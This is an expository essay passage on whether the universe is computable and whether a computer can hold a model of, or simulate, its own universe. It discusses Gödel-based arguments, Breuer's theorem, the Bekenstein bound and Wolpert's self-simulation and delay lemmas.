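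*The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* (Nielsen, 2015) suggests that the principle probably needs to allow approximation in general. It also includes quantum computers, which can't simulate any processes that ordinary computers can't, but make many simulations practical. Even in this form, the principle had not been derived from the laws of physics as of 2015. John Preskill and his collaborators had shown how to simulate several simple quantum field theories efficiently, but not the full Standard Model of particle physics. It was less clear whether general relativity could be simulated, because the theory breaks down at singularities, and physicists had no agreed theory of quantum gravity to test.

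### A program can't pick the outcome

Quantum mechanics predicts probabilities. A program can calculate that an atom has a 50% chance of decaying in the next hour, but not whether it will decay. Feynman considered having a computer either calculate the probability of every possible arrangement of a system or imitate the system by making random choices with the same odds.

Calculating all the probabilities soon becomes impractical, because R particles on N points in space have N^R possible arrangements. Two particles on ten points have 100 arrangements, while ten particles have ten billion. Feynman wanted the size of the computer to grow only in proportion to the volume of space and time it simulates, but this method needs a computer that grows much faster. The number of quantum amplitudes grows in the same way, so he suggested building the computer from quantum parts. His objection is about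 the time and memory required, since an ordinary computer with unlimited amounts of both could still do the calculation.

Imitation takes less computation, but it matches nature only statistically. If we repeat an experiment many times in the laboratory and on the computer, the frequencies of the outcomes will agree within the usual margin of error, but any single pair of runs may differ. Feynman accepted this: "nature's unpredictable; how do you expect to predict it with a computer?" Statistical agreement doesn't help an agent that wants to know what will happen tomorrow.

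Wolpert describes the standard way to add chance to a Turing machine, which is to give it an extra tape of random bits. If those bits happened to match every chance event in nature, the program would reproduce the actual history. But nobody could know the right bits before the events took place.

Whether a program could simulate the universe exactly depends partly on how we interpret quantum mechanics. In Hugh Everett's interpretation, which Deutsch favours, every possible outcome occurs in some branch of the universe, and all the branches together evolve deterministically. A program could compute the state of all the branches, but an agent couldn't use the result to predict which outcome it was about to see. If chance is a basic feature of nature and only one outcome occurs, no program can reliably produce the universe's later state.

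### Copying the present state

Quantum mechanics also restricts the input. The no-cloning theorem, proved in 1982 by William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek and independently by Dennis Dieks, shows that no machine can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state.

To prove this, suppose that a machine copies a qubit in state 0 to give the pair 00, and a qubit in state 1 to give the pair 11. Quantum evolution is linear, which means that the result for a combination of states is the same combination of the separate results. Given a qubit in an equal combination of 0 and 1, the machine therefore produces an equal combination of 00 and 11, and the two qubits always agree when we measure them. Two true copies would be independent and would disagree half the time, so the machine has linked the two qubits without copying the first.

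Deutsch points out that we can prepare a quantum system in any permitted state, but we can't in general find out what state a system is already in by measuring it. A quantum computer could take on the original state, but only by removing it from the system it came from, which would change the universe the computer was supposed to simulate.

None of this shows that the universe is uncomputable. We can prepare a known state as often as we like, so the theorem doesn't prevent a simulator that already knows the state from working. Aaronson similarly notes that hypothetical simulators outside our universe would choose its initial conditions, while a simulator inside would have to reconstruct them. An agent inside might still avoid copying the present state if the universe had a simple initial state and the agent knew it. But if chance is real, calculating forward from that initial state would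 give the odds of many possible presents without identifying the actual one.

### An argument from Gödel's theorem

Some physicists argue that the universe is uncomputable for a reason unrelated to endless digits or chance. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, reason as follows:

1. General relativity breaks down at singularities, so a deeper theory of quantum gravity must explain how space and time arise.
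2. This theory is a formal system, which consists of a language, a list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems.
3. The system is consistent and can express arithmetic. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, some true sentences in its language have no proof.
4. These sentences correspond to physical facts, such as the detailed states of particular black holes. A complete theory therefore needs a "truth predicate", which identifies truths that no algorithm could derive.
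5. The universe comes from this larger "Meta-Theory of Everything". A simulation follows an algorithm and would leave out the non-algorithmic part, so the universe is "definitely not a simulation".

Gödel's theorem applies to a system that meets the three conditions given in *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (2026): an algorithm can list its theorems, it contains no contradiction, and it can express elementary arithmetic. The paper's move from arithmetic to black holes is harder to defend. Faizal and colleagues define a true sentence as one that holds for the natural numbers, which doesn't explain what would make a sentence about a black hole true. They also don't identify any black-hole state that their theorem makes impossible to derive.

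They also misstate a result by Gregory Chaitin. Chaitin proved that, above a certain limit, a formal system can't prove that any particular string has complexity that high. They cite him for the claim that a formal system can't decide any sentence whose own complexity exceeds a certain limit. That claim is false, because a sentence stating that a random million-digit number equals itself is extremely complex in this sense, yet anyone can prove it.

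### The Game of Life

The main objection is that a system can follow its rules without proving anything about them. *Provability vs. Execution* (Redden, 2025) illustrates this with John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on an unlimited square grid. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are.

Patterns in this grid can work as a universal computer, so no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down. But we can still simulate a finite pattern exactly up to any chosen time. Each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its eight neighbours, so we can find the pattern's state after a million steps by applying the rule a million times.

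We can apply the argument of Faizal and colleagues to the Game of Life. A formal theory of the game is consistent and can express arithmetic, so it leaves some truths unproved. We could add a truth predicate that correctly identifies every pattern that never settles, and no program could reproduce that predicate. The same reasoning would imply that nobody can simulate the Game of Life, but people do it on ordinary laptops. They can because the game's rule doesn't use the truth predicate, so Faizal and colleagues would have to show that the laws of nature do use one.

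They regard known undecidable problems in physics as empirical support. One concerns the spectral gap, the difference between a material's lowest energy level and the next. No algorithm can decide in general whether an infinite lattice of atoms has such a gap. But according to Nature's *Paradox at the heart of mathematics makes physics problem unanswerable*, the undecidability arises "at infinity", and real pieces of material are finite, so scientists can measure or simulate their properties. Wolpert also says that such undecidable properties don't contradict the physical thesis, because no experiment can measure them.

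Redden argues that an uncomputable universe would need hypercomputation, a physical process that computes what no Turing machine can. Quantum theory's general postulates don't exclude this, but there is no evidence for it. Aaronson reports that Roger Penrose, who believes in such processes, points to a proposal by Robert Geroch and James Hartle. Some approaches to quantum gravity add up contributions from all possible four-dimensional spaces, and no algorithm can always tell whether two descriptions give the same space. One of Aaronson's readers objected that this shows only that one method of calculation is uncomputable, and another might work. Aaronson thinks quantum gravity probably supports computability, because many imagined hypercomputers would need so much energy in so small a region that they would collapse into black holes.

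### The published replies

Redden's comment is a short personal project without peer review, but its central point is standard computer science. The letters in the journal that published the original paper were more favourable. Khan (2026), whom the original paper thanks for useful discussions, praised it in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything* and asked for clarification that "non-algorithmic understanding" belongs to nature and not just to human minds. *Discussion on Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, another letter, agreed that the universe can't be a simulation but rejected the search for a complete theory. *The Meta-Theory of Everything and the Retreat into Mysticism* (2026), a critical post on the philosophy blog Against Professional Philosophy, accepted that undecidability is fundamental but considered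 the appeal to non-algorithmic understanding closer to theology or poetry than to physics.

In *Reply to "Discussion on the Faizal-Krauss-Shabir-Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything"*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2026) answered Khan but didn't mention Redden. They agreed that their claim concerns nature, and said that unprovable truths are "actualized" in the physical world just as solutions to Einstein's equations are. In their view, reality either includes these non-algorithmic truths or is inconsistent.

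The Game of Life shows that a system can be computable and consistent even when a theory of it is incomplete. Every step of a pattern's history can be computed, even if the pattern never settles. In that case, the statement "this pattern never settles" is true, whether or not anyone can prove it.

In *Gödel's undecidability theorems and the search for a theory of everything*, Kiefer (2023) drew a more cautious conclusion from the same theorems. He argued that physicists could recognise a final theory as final only if space and time consisted of separate units at the deepest level. This would limit what physicists can know about their theories, but it wouldn't prevent a computer from running one.

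### What a simulator inside can take for granted

The physical Church-Turing thesis is therefore a well-supported but unproven assumption. The case for it is stronger for approximate simulation than for exact simulation, and stronger for probabilities than for single outcomes. Wolpert assumes it to study whether a universe could contain a computer that simulates that universe.

To test self-simulation fairly, we can give the simulator a deterministic, computable law and a finite initial state that it knows exactly. Someone running the Game of Life on a laptop has all of this. A computer built from live cells inside the game could have it too, but its memory and time would still be limited because it is part of the grid.

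## Can a complete model of the universe fit inside part of it?

A computer built from live cells in the Game of Life has to store any description of the grid in its own cells, and it has fewer cells than the grid.

### Counting the states

Suppose the agent has M possible states, including the contents of its memory, and the rest of the universe has K. If every state of the agent can occur alongside every state of the rest, the whole universe has M × K possible states. A complete model needs a different agent state for each state of the whole. For a finite agent, this is possible only if K is 1, which means nothing outside the agent can vary.

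If three of the toy universe's eight cells form the agent, the agent has 8 possible states and the other five cells have 32, which gives 256 possible rows. Each agent state occurs in 32 of those rows. If the agent uses its state to name one complete row, that answer is correct in at most one of the 32, so the agent is right in at most 8 of the 256 rows.

Encoding the model more cleverly doesn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on how the agent stores it. Using more cells helps only a little. An agent of seven cells has 128 states, and each still fits two rows. An agent of all eight cells matches the universe perfectly, but only because it is then the whole universe and not a part of it.

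The argument assumes that every combination of agent and surroundings is possible. If the law and the starting state rule out enough combinations, a part can carry complete information about the whole. For example, when the toy universe started with only its fourth cell on, it passed through just five different rows. The first four cells read 0001, 0010, 0100, 1010 and 0000 in turn, all different, so anyone who knew the rule and the starting row could work out the other four cells from them.

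### Breuer's theorem

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved a related result that doesn't depend on cells or bits. He showed that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether their laws are deterministic or involve chance.

*Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) argues that anything an observer finds out must appear in the observer's own state, for instance as the position of a pointer or the contents of a memory. If we take the state of the whole system and ignore everything outside the observer, we get what is called the restricted state. At least two different states of the whole system have the same restricted state, so the observer's own state can't show which one is real. *Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements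 and State Collapse* (2010) describes the same problem in reverse, as an ambiguous inference from the observer's state back to the state of the whole system.

This reasoning assumes that the observer's results are part of the observer's own state, and that the whole system can differ in some way while the observer's state stays the same. The second assumption is easy to accept in classical physics, because the observer has fewer independently variable quantities than the system that contains it.

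In the quantum case, Breuer assumed that the restricted state is the partial trace, which gives the probabilities for every measurement on the observer alone. For example, one pair of qubits might be in an equal combination of 00 and 11, and another pair in an equal combination of 01 and 10. In both pairs, each qubit on its own is equally likely to read 0 or 1. The pairs differ only in whether their two qubits agree. If the observer is one of these qubits, its own state can't show which kind of pair it belongs to. Breuer concluded that observers can't measure such correlations between themselves and an outside system. Physicists call these EPR correlations, after a 1935 paper by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen.

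The theorem concerns states at a single moment, so it holds whether they change by a fixed law or by chance. Its implications for the future do depend on the law. If different present states always lead to different later states, an agent that can't tell two present states apart can't tell which of two futures will follow. But the toy rule turns both the empty row and the striped row 01010101 into an empty row. An agent made of the first, third and fifth cells has all its cells off in both rows, so it could predict the next row exactly without knowing the present one.

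The theorem leaves open that an observer could sometimes be right about the whole. An observer that can't distinguish all of the whole's states might still identify some of them, or might hold a true description of the state the whole is actually in.

### Can an observer know its own state?

Counting states doesn't rule out an agent having a complete description of itself alone, because the agent has exactly as many states as it needs to describe. In *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, Aerts later argued that even this is impossible. He used a diagonal argument, a proof that constructs a case that does the opposite of whatever a given predictor or observer concludes about it.

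Aerts treats a state as the collection of properties that hold in it, and each property has a yes-or-no test. An observer that performs a test ends up in a state that indicates "yes" or "no". An observation is perfect only if the observer would get the right answer for every state the tested system might be in. This excludes an observer that always indicates "yes" and is sometimes right by accident. For properties with a definite answer, Aerts also requires the observer to have a reversed state, which swaps "yes" and "no" and so tests whether the property is absent.

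Suppose an observer can perfectly observe one of its own properties, and can also perfectly observe that it does so. In its reversed state, it examines itself and indicates that it isn't a perfect observer. But if that answer is correct, it has observed itself perfectly, so it should have given the opposite answer. Aerts compares this to the liar paradox. He concludes that every observer has some property it can't observe perfectly, and therefore can't fully know its own state. A second observer could check the first, but would face the same problem when observing itself.

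In his proof, Aerts requires an observer studying itself to give the right answer in every one of its states, yet he also requires a reversed state that gives the opposite answer. These requirements seem to conflict before the paradox arises. We may therefore learn more from the proof about this definition of perfect observation than about what a physical observer can find out. Aerts accepts that real observers can observe many properties with a high probability of success. He argues only that they cannot confirm that an observation was perfect.

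Breuer's reasoning is simpler and needs weaker assumptions, so it gives the firmer limit. Neither result rules out a short description of the whole.

### A short description of a large state

MIRI's chapter on world-models argues that a fully detailed model of the environment must include a fully detailed model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent. It concludes that "an agent can't fit inside its own head." This is true of a model that lists every detail separately, but some large states have short descriptions.

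A row of a million cells that alternates between on and off takes a million digits to write out, but a one-line program can print it. Similarly, the rule, the starting row and the step number are enough to specify any later row of the toy universe. The step number adds little, since even one million takes only 20 binary digits. The Planck time, about 5 × 10^−44 seconds, is the scale at which quantum effects and gravity become comparable. If our universe were deterministic and took one step per Planck time, the number of steps since the Big Bang would take only about 200 bits to write.

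Most possible states can't be shortened like this. There are 2^n possible states of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs that are more than ten bits shorter than the state. Each program can print at most one state, so fewer than one state in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Compression works only for particular kinds of states, so it doesn't refute the counting argument, which is about storing any state that might occur.

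Our universe could be one of the exceptions. The laws of physics are much shorter than a list of every particle's position, and the early universe may have been simple. But if some events are truly random, a complete description must also include the outcome of every random event, and there might be no shorter way to write those outcomes down.

### Programs that contain themselves

A self-description might seem to require an endless series of smaller ones, because the description has to include itself. Programmers avoid this with a quine, a program that prints its own source code. The same trick works in English:

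Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction will write exactly the text above. The reader copies the quoted words twice, once to reproduce the instruction and once to reproduce the quotation, so the quotation doesn't need to contain a copy of itself. A quine does the same with a piece of text that it prints once as instructions and once as data. Kleene's recursion theorem extends the idea to programs that calculate with their own code.

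Quines show that something finite can contain a complete description of its own program. They don't refute the counting argument, because source code is only part of a machine's state. When a laptop runs a quine, the source code doesn't describe the operating system, the battery's charge, the motion of the laptop's atoms or even the memory that holds the half-finished output.

An agent in a simple universe might not need a quine. Suppose the universe starts from a short row that contains no agents, and an agent develops after many steps. The agent could write the rule and the starting row in its notebook. These would describe a universe in which the agent and its notebook later appear, without the agent having to describe itself or the notebook explicitly.

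### Storing a description, working it out and knowing it is right

To learn anything specific from the notebook, the agent has to run the rule. The result is as large as the universe, so the agent can't hold all of it at once, but it can work out small pieces. For example, in a row of a million cells that follows the toy rule, the agent needs at most 101 cells of the starting row and 2,500 updates to find one cell's state 50 steps ahead. It could then erase its work and start on the next cell.

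This method saves memory but takes more time. Working out the whole row one cell at a time would take 2.5 billion updates, while updating entire rows would take only 50 million. The method also saves less memory as the agent looks further ahead, because the stretch of cells that affects the prediction eventually covers the whole row.

An agent that can't work out everything its description implies has what MIRI calls logical uncertainty, as opposed to ordinary uncertainty about which universe it is in.

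Knowing that the description is correct is a separate problem. Suppose an agent occupies the first four cells of the toy universe and believes that only the fourth cell was on at the start. If the seventh cell was on too, the agent's cells would still read 0001 at step 0 and 0010 at step 1, as it expected. At step 2 they would read 1100 instead of 0100. Before step 2, the agent's state would be the same whether its description was true or false.

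In this case the mistake shows up after two steps, but in a larger universe it could take much longer, and some differences might never reach the agent. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, reach a similar conclusion from a general model of physical interactions. They prove that increasing a component's ability to observe or represent can't give it a complete representation of the whole system. They conclude that a system can't in general test its self-model by experiment.

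An agent could still have good reasons to believe its description. The description might be short, fit everything the agent had seen and make accurate predictions. Scientists trust physical theories for the same reasons, but these reasons don't rule out every other universe in which the agent would be in the same state. An agent may also have to learn even though none of its descriptions is true.

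### Maps within maps

The counting argument fails for infinite systems. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, since we can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on. In the same way, an infinite part can have as many states as the infinite whole.

At the end of the nineteenth century, the American philosopher Josiah Royce imagined a perfect map of England drawn on the ground somewhere in England. Because the map is part of the country, it must include a smaller map of itself, which must include a still smaller one, and so on without end. Royce saw no contradiction in this, as long as the map could contain infinite detail.

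We can build a similar map out of digits. Take an endless row of cells, and let the agent consist of every second cell, starting with the second. The agent's first cell copies the first cell of the whole row, its second cell copies the second cell of the row, and so on. If the cells outside the agent begin 1, 0, 1, 1, the full row has to begin 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. The agent's cells then begin 1, 1, 0, 1, which matches the start of the row. However we fill the cells outside the agent, there is exactly one way to fill the agent's cells so that they describe the entire row, including themselves.

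The reasoning behind Breuer's theorem still applies. If we change an outside cell and leave the agent alone, the map becomes wrong, but the agent's state is the same as before. An infinite agent can hold a perfect map of its universe, but it can't distinguish all the states its universe might be in.

Keeping the map accurate would also be difficult, because a change to the first cell requires simultaneous changes to the second, fourth, eighth and so on. If effects travel at a limited speed, the distant copies will be out of date.

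Royce's map is impossible in practice because matter is made of atoms. If England is about 600 kilometres long and the scale is 1:1,000, the first map is 600 metres long and the second, inside it, is 60 centimetres long. The fifth is 0.6 nanometres long, or a few atoms across, and the sixth would be smaller than an atom.

### How many bits does the universe hold?

The Bekenstein bound gives a more general reason to think that a physical agent has finitely many states. For a system of radius R and energy E, the maximum number of bits is

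2πER / (ħc ln 2)

where ħ is Planck's reduced constant and c is the speed of light. A one-kilogram computer with a radius of ten centimetres could hold at most about 2.6 × 10^42 bits, no matter how anyone built it. That is far more than any existing computer can store, but it is finite, so the counting argument applies.

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Seth Lloyd (2002) estimated the computational limits of everything within the cosmic horizon, the region from which light could have reached us since the Big Bang. He measured memory by the number of distinct quantum states available. To find the maximum, he imagined converting all matter into radiation, which gives about 10^90 bits. Storing that much would use every degree of freedom of every particle.

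Gravity might store information too. Lloyd combined the Bekenstein bound with the holographic principle, a proposal that the information in a region depends on the area of its boundary, not its volume. This raises the estimate to about 10^120 bits. He warned that an accurate figure would require a full quantum theory of gravity, which physicists don't have.

To estimate the number of operations, Lloyd used a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, which limits a system with energy E to 2E/πħ operations per second. For all the energy within the horizon, the limit on operations since the Big Bang is again about 10^120. Lloyd showed that this is roughly the square of the universe's age in Planck times.

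These figures are rough because Lloyd ignored factors such as 2π and took the universe to be about 10 billion years old. With an age of 13.8 billion years, the square of the age in Planck times is about 6 × 10^121, close to the 10^122 qubits that Aaronson gives for the observable universe. Lloyd's estimate also leaves out anything beyond the horizon, where the universe may go on forever.

Lloyd interprets his totals as the most bits that a computer made from all the matter in the observable universe could have stored, and the most operations it could have performed. He also interprets them as the minimum that a quantum computer would need to simulate that universe directly. The simulation would therefore use the entire observable universe. A computer made from a tenth of the matter, in a tenth of the space, could store only about 10^89 of the 10^90 bits needed. Lloyd's deliberately high estimate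 for all the computers in the world in 2001 was 10^21 bits.

He also suggests, more controversially, that we can regard the universe as a computer that is mostly "computing" its own evolution. In the counting argument, this is the case where K is 1. The universe reaches its later state without any part of it having a forecast of that state.

Lloyd's minimum applies to a direct simulation, which stores the full state as it runs. The minimum doesn't limit the length of a description like the one in the agent's notebook.

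## Can a computer work out its own future state before reaching it?

An agent with the universe's rule and starting row in its notebook still has to run the rule, and the universe keeps changing while it does. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a computer running its own universe's rule can work out the exact state of that universe, itself included, at a chosen time. But if it keeps its answer, it can't finish until that time has passed.

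Wolpert posted the first version online in April 2024. He published the work in *Journal of Physics: Complexity* in November 2025, as *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, and revised the online version again in March 2026. The central claim is the same in both abstracts, and the 2026 version includes the full proofs.

### A finite environment and a growing computer

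Wolpert divides the universe into a computer and its environment. W is the set of states the environment can be in, and N is the set of states the computer can be in, so the possible states of the universe form the set W × N. Time passes in ticks, and the computer carries out one step per tick. The law g takes the starting states of the environment and the computer, w_0 and n_0, and gives their states at any later tick t:

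g(t, w_0, n_0) = (w_t, n_t)

The environment has a finite number of states and never grows. The computer holds a finite amount of data at any moment but can add memory whenever it runs out. The counting argument therefore doesn't apply to this model, because it assumes that the agent has a fixed number of states. A growing computer can list all the bits it held at an earlier time because it has more bits now than it did then.

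The extra memory has to come from outside W. In sketching how the model might apply to our universe, Wolpert assumes an isolated region whose contents can vary in infinitely many independent ways. If the Bekenstein bound holds, the contents of any region of finite size and energy can vary in only finitely many independent ways.

He also uses "universe" to mean any part of a universe, and his description of that part may leave out microscopic detail. The computer's state usually means only the contents of its memory. A simulation therefore gives the computer's logical state (the bits it holds), not its microstate (the full physical condition of the matter that holds them).

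The proofs rely on two assumptions about the law. The first is the physical Church-Turing thesis, which here means only that a Turing machine can compute g. The second, which Wolpert calls the reverse physical Church-Turing thesis, is that the universe contains a universal computer. For every program and every input on which that program finishes, the universe must have some starting state from which its computer will produce the program's output, though nobody has to be able to set up that state.

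A universe can satisfy one thesis without the other. The eight-cell toy universe has a computable law, but with only 256 states it is too small to contain a universal computer. The Game of Life satisfies both theses.

In this model, one universe simulates another if its computer can work out the other's complete state at any tick, from any starting state. The computer must write the states of the other universe's environment and computer to its memory, then halt.

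### Simulating another universe

The simpler of the two main results, the simulation lemma, is that a universe containing a universal computer can simulate any universe with a computable law. If a law is computable, some program computes it. A universal computer can run any program, including this one, with the simulated universe's starting state and the chosen tick as input. A computer in the Game of Life could simulate the toy universe this way.

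This method fails when the two universes are the same. The program's input then has to include the starting contents of the computer's memory, but the memory contains the program and its input. If the program is 1,000 bits long and the environment's state is another 100, the memory needs 1,100 bits plus enough bits to describe the whole memory. No finite length satisfies this if the computer stores the description of its memory bit for bit.

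Wolpert compares this difficulty to an old argument that no machine could make a copy of itself without destroying itself. John von Neumann refuted that argument by designing a pattern in a cellular automaton that builds a copy of itself and survives.

### Kleene's recursion theorem

The solution is a more powerful version of the quine, a program that prints its own source code. Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem applies to any computable procedure Q that takes two inputs, some data x and the text of a program. It guarantees that some program e, when run on x, gives the same result as Q(x, e). A programmer can therefore write a program as if its finished text were already available to it.

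Wolpert picks a tick, which he writes as Δt, and chooses a Q suited to the problem. His Q takes the environment's starting state w_0 and a program n, and it computes what state the universe would be in at tick Δt if the computer had started with n in its memory. Kleene's theorem then supplies a program n* with this property:

the output of n* on input w_0 = g(Δt, w_0, n*)

We can build n* in four steps:

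1. Write a helper program H that takes two inputs, a text t and the environment's state w_0.
2. Have H begin by writing out a new program: "Run t, giving it t and w_0 as inputs." This is a simple editing job, since H only has to insert t in two places.
3. Have H then apply Q to w_0 and the new program. This works out what the universe would do if the computer had started with the new program in its memory.
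4. Let n* be the new program that results when t is the text of H itself. It reads: "Run H, giving it H and w_0 as inputs."

When the computer runs n*, it runs H on the text of H. In step 2, H writes out "Run H, giving it H and w_0 as inputs", which is n*. In step 3, H works out the future of a universe whose computer started with n*. Like a quine, n* doesn't need to contain a copy of itself, because it rebuilds its own text from H.

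To get from an abstract program to a computer in the universe, Wolpert needs a stronger form of the reverse thesis, in which the computer's memory starts with only the program and the program's input comes from the environment. A computer that starts with n* in an environment in state w_0 will then run n* on w_0. It outputs the state at tick Δt of a universe that started with w_0 and n*, which is the computer's own universe. This result is the self-simulation lemma.

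Taken literally, the stronger thesis requires every finite string of bits to be a possible state of the environment, but a finite environment has too few states. This small flaw is easy to repair, because the proof only uses inputs that are states of the environment, and Wolpert elsewhere allows for weaker versions with a restricted set of inputs.

The same n* works for every starting state of the environment. A different Δt needs a different program, because Δt is part of the program's text. An algorithm can construct the right program from the law and the chosen Δt.

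Wolpert illustrates the lemma with a person who loads such a program onto a laptop, feeds it the current state of everything outside the laptop, isolates the laptop and starts the program. That person is part of the environment, so the simulation covers them too. Feeding in the data would take longer for a larger environment, so Wolpert suggests giving the computer a special instruction that copies everything in one tick. He leaves open whether the no-cloning theorem rules out self-simulation in a quantum universe.

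### Why the answer comes late

The self-simulation lemma guarantees that the computer will finish, but not when. Wolpert's delay lemma shows that it finishes after tick Δt. The proof supposes that it finishes at or before Δt and derives a contradiction:

1. The computer keeps its answer once it has finished, so the answer is in its memory at tick Δt.
2. The answer is the complete state of the universe at tick Δt. It consists of the environment's state and the contents of the computer's memory at that tick.
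3. The memory at tick Δt therefore contains the environment's state together with a full copy of the memory at tick Δt.
4. If the environment has more than one possible state, it takes at least one bit to describe. The memory would have to be at least one bit longer than itself, which is impossible.

For example, if the memory holds 1,000 bits at tick Δt and the environment's state takes another 100, the answer is 1,100 bits long and can't fit in the memory at that tick. It can fit later, once the memory has grown, because it only has to describe the state at Δt.

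Step 4 depends on how the computer writes down a pair of states. Wolpert assumes that adding an item to a list never makes its code shorter, but the proof needs the code for the pair to be strictly longer than the code for the memory alone. Some standard ways of numbering pairs don't guarantee this. One assigns 0 to the pair (0, 0), so a memory containing 0 would be a correct record of both an environment in state 0 and itself. The proof works if the computer writes out the environment's bits and then the memory's bits, and if the memory is finite. An infinite row of cells can contain a perfect map of itself.

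Step 1 matters more for what the lemma means. Suppose the environment is a lamp that is on at even ticks and off at odd ones. By tick 20, a computer could write "At tick 100 the lamp is on and this memory is blank", then erase the sentence by tick 50 and leave its memory blank. The sentence would describe the lamp and the memory completely and correctly, 80 ticks in advance. It wouldn't count as a simulation under Wolpert's definition, because the computer doesn't keep it. So the lemma rules out an early finish only for a computer that preserves its answer. But no computer of this kind can hold the answer at the tick the answer describes, whether or not it erases things later.

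The lemma also doesn't estimate how long the delay is. A delay of one tick would avoid the contradiction. Wolpert lists as an open problem how small the ratio of finishing time to Δt can be, and how that ratio depends on the size of the environment. Each run finishes after its own target time, but a run for a later Δt may finish sooner than a run for an earlier one because they use different programs.

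### Waiting, counting and computing

Since the answer arrives late anyway, a computer might get it without doing any real simulation. Wolpert discusses several ways of "cheating". In the crudest, the computer observes the state instead of predicting it. Its memory stays blank until tick Δt, and it then copies down the state of the environment. Because its own memory was blank at that tick, the copy is a complete record of the universe at Δt.

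Wolpert introduces shielding to exclude this. A computer is shielded after tick k if its later states depend only on its own state at tick k, whatever state the environment was in at that tick. If k is much smaller than Δt, the computer has to work from old information. The condition only rules out the environment affecting the computer, so the computer may still warm or push its surroundings. Whether any real hardware could meet the condition is a question for physics.

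A shielded computer can still postpone most of the work until after the chosen tick. Suppose Δt is 1,000. The computer reads the environment's starting state and then only counts to 1,000. At that tick, its memory contains the target, the starting state and the finished count. It leaves all this in place, saves the state its processor was in at that tick, and uses a second copy of the starting state to calculate the environment's state at tick 1,000. Once it adds the result to the end of its memory, the whole memory is an exact record of the universe at tick 1,000.

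Wolpert considers this a milder form of cheating. The computer does calculate the environment's state, but its own state is easy to predict because it is known in advance that the computer will only be counting. The example shows that the definition of self-simulation is easy to satisfy, since a computer can arrange to have a simple history instead of having to retrace a complicated one.

In Wolpert's last example, which he calls nested simulation, the computer works on the simulation the whole time. It reads in the environment's starting state, then calculates the environment's state at the moment it finished reading. When that calculation ends, it calculates the environment's state at the moment the new calculation began, and so on without halting. It never erases a result.

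The table uses invented numbers for illustration. The computer finishes reading at tick 1 and needs 10 ticks to work out each tick of the environment's history. The table leaves out the short notes on the processor's state.

| Tick | Environment states in memory | The memory is an exact record of the universe at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | tick 0 | – |
| 11 | ticks 0 and 1 | tick 1 |
| 111 | ticks 0, 1 and 11 | tick 11 |
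| 1,111 | ticks 0, 1, 11 and 111 | tick 111 |

At tick 11, for instance, the computer's memory contains the environment's states at ticks 0 and 1. A complete record of the universe at tick 11 consists of that memory plus the environment's state at tick 11. By tick 111, the computer has calculated that state and added it to the end of its memory. It doesn't need to copy its old memory, because it is still at the front.

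The computer gets exact records of some ticks and skips the rest. It also falls further behind as it runs. Its latest record is 100 ticks old at tick 111 and 1,000 ticks old at tick 1,111.

### Where the regress stops

A common objection to self-simulation is that the simulated universe contains a simulated computer running a simulation that contains another computer, and so on forever. No computer could finish an endless series of simulations in a finite time.

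The delay removes the problem. Suppose that simulating one tick of the universe takes 10 real ticks. At tick 1,000,000, the computer's memory holds the state of the universe at tick 100,000. That state includes the computer's memory at tick 100,000, which holds the state at tick 10,000. The nesting continues through the states at ticks 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. At tick 1 the computer hasn't yet simulated anything, so its memory contains only what it started with, and the series ends after six levels.

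If the simulation kept pace with the universe, the memory at tick 1,000,000 would hold the state at that tick, which would include that same memory, and so on without end. The delay lemma rules this out.

The levels also take little memory to store. In the nested simulation, each new level adds a description of the environment. If each description takes 100 bits, the memory at tick 1,111,111 holds seven of them, or 700 bits plus the notes. Running ten times longer would add another 100 bits. The memory needed grows slowly but without limit, so a computer with a fixed memory would eventually have to stop.

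Unlike the agent in *Embedded Agency*, which is much smaller than its world, Wolpert's computer needs a memory at least as large as a full description of its environment, because its final answer contains that description. By tick 11, the computer in the table holds twice as many bits as it takes to describe everything outside it. In our universe, a computer that large would have to contain much of the matter it was supposed to be simulating.

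Wolpert writes of an "infinite regress of copies" of the people in a self-simulating universe. A step-by-step simulation would produce infinitely many copies only if it ran forever. Each level lags behind the one that contains it, so only finitely many copies exist at any given step.

The same point applies to Wolpert's reply to the physicist Sean Carroll, who argued that simulations within simulations must come to an end because each level has less computing power than the one above. Wolpert answers that self-simulation disproves this, since every level contains the same computer and can run the same programs. He is right about the programs, but in the illustration each level has had a tenth of the running time of the level above, so in any finite run the last level hasn't had time to simulate anything.

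### Could we be our own simulation?

Wolpert takes the self-simulation lemma to mean that we might be a simulation running on a computer that we operate ourselves. There would then be two identical instances of us, one using the computer and one inside it. He argues that we could not find out by experiment which one we were, and that asking which is real is meaningless.

Much of this conclusion comes from how he sets up the model, which he says makes no distinction between real and simulated universes. The lemma proves that a computer can end up with an exact description of an earlier state of its universe, including any people in it. Whether calculating a description of a person creates a person is a separate philosophical question.

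The answer is less obvious than it might seem because the definition of simulation requires the computer to produce the state at one chosen tick, but not to go through the ticks before it. If the law allows shortcuts, the computer could correctly describe someone at forty without calculating anything about their first thirty-nine years. Wolpert notes that his results also hold for a stricter definition that requires a series of states in order.

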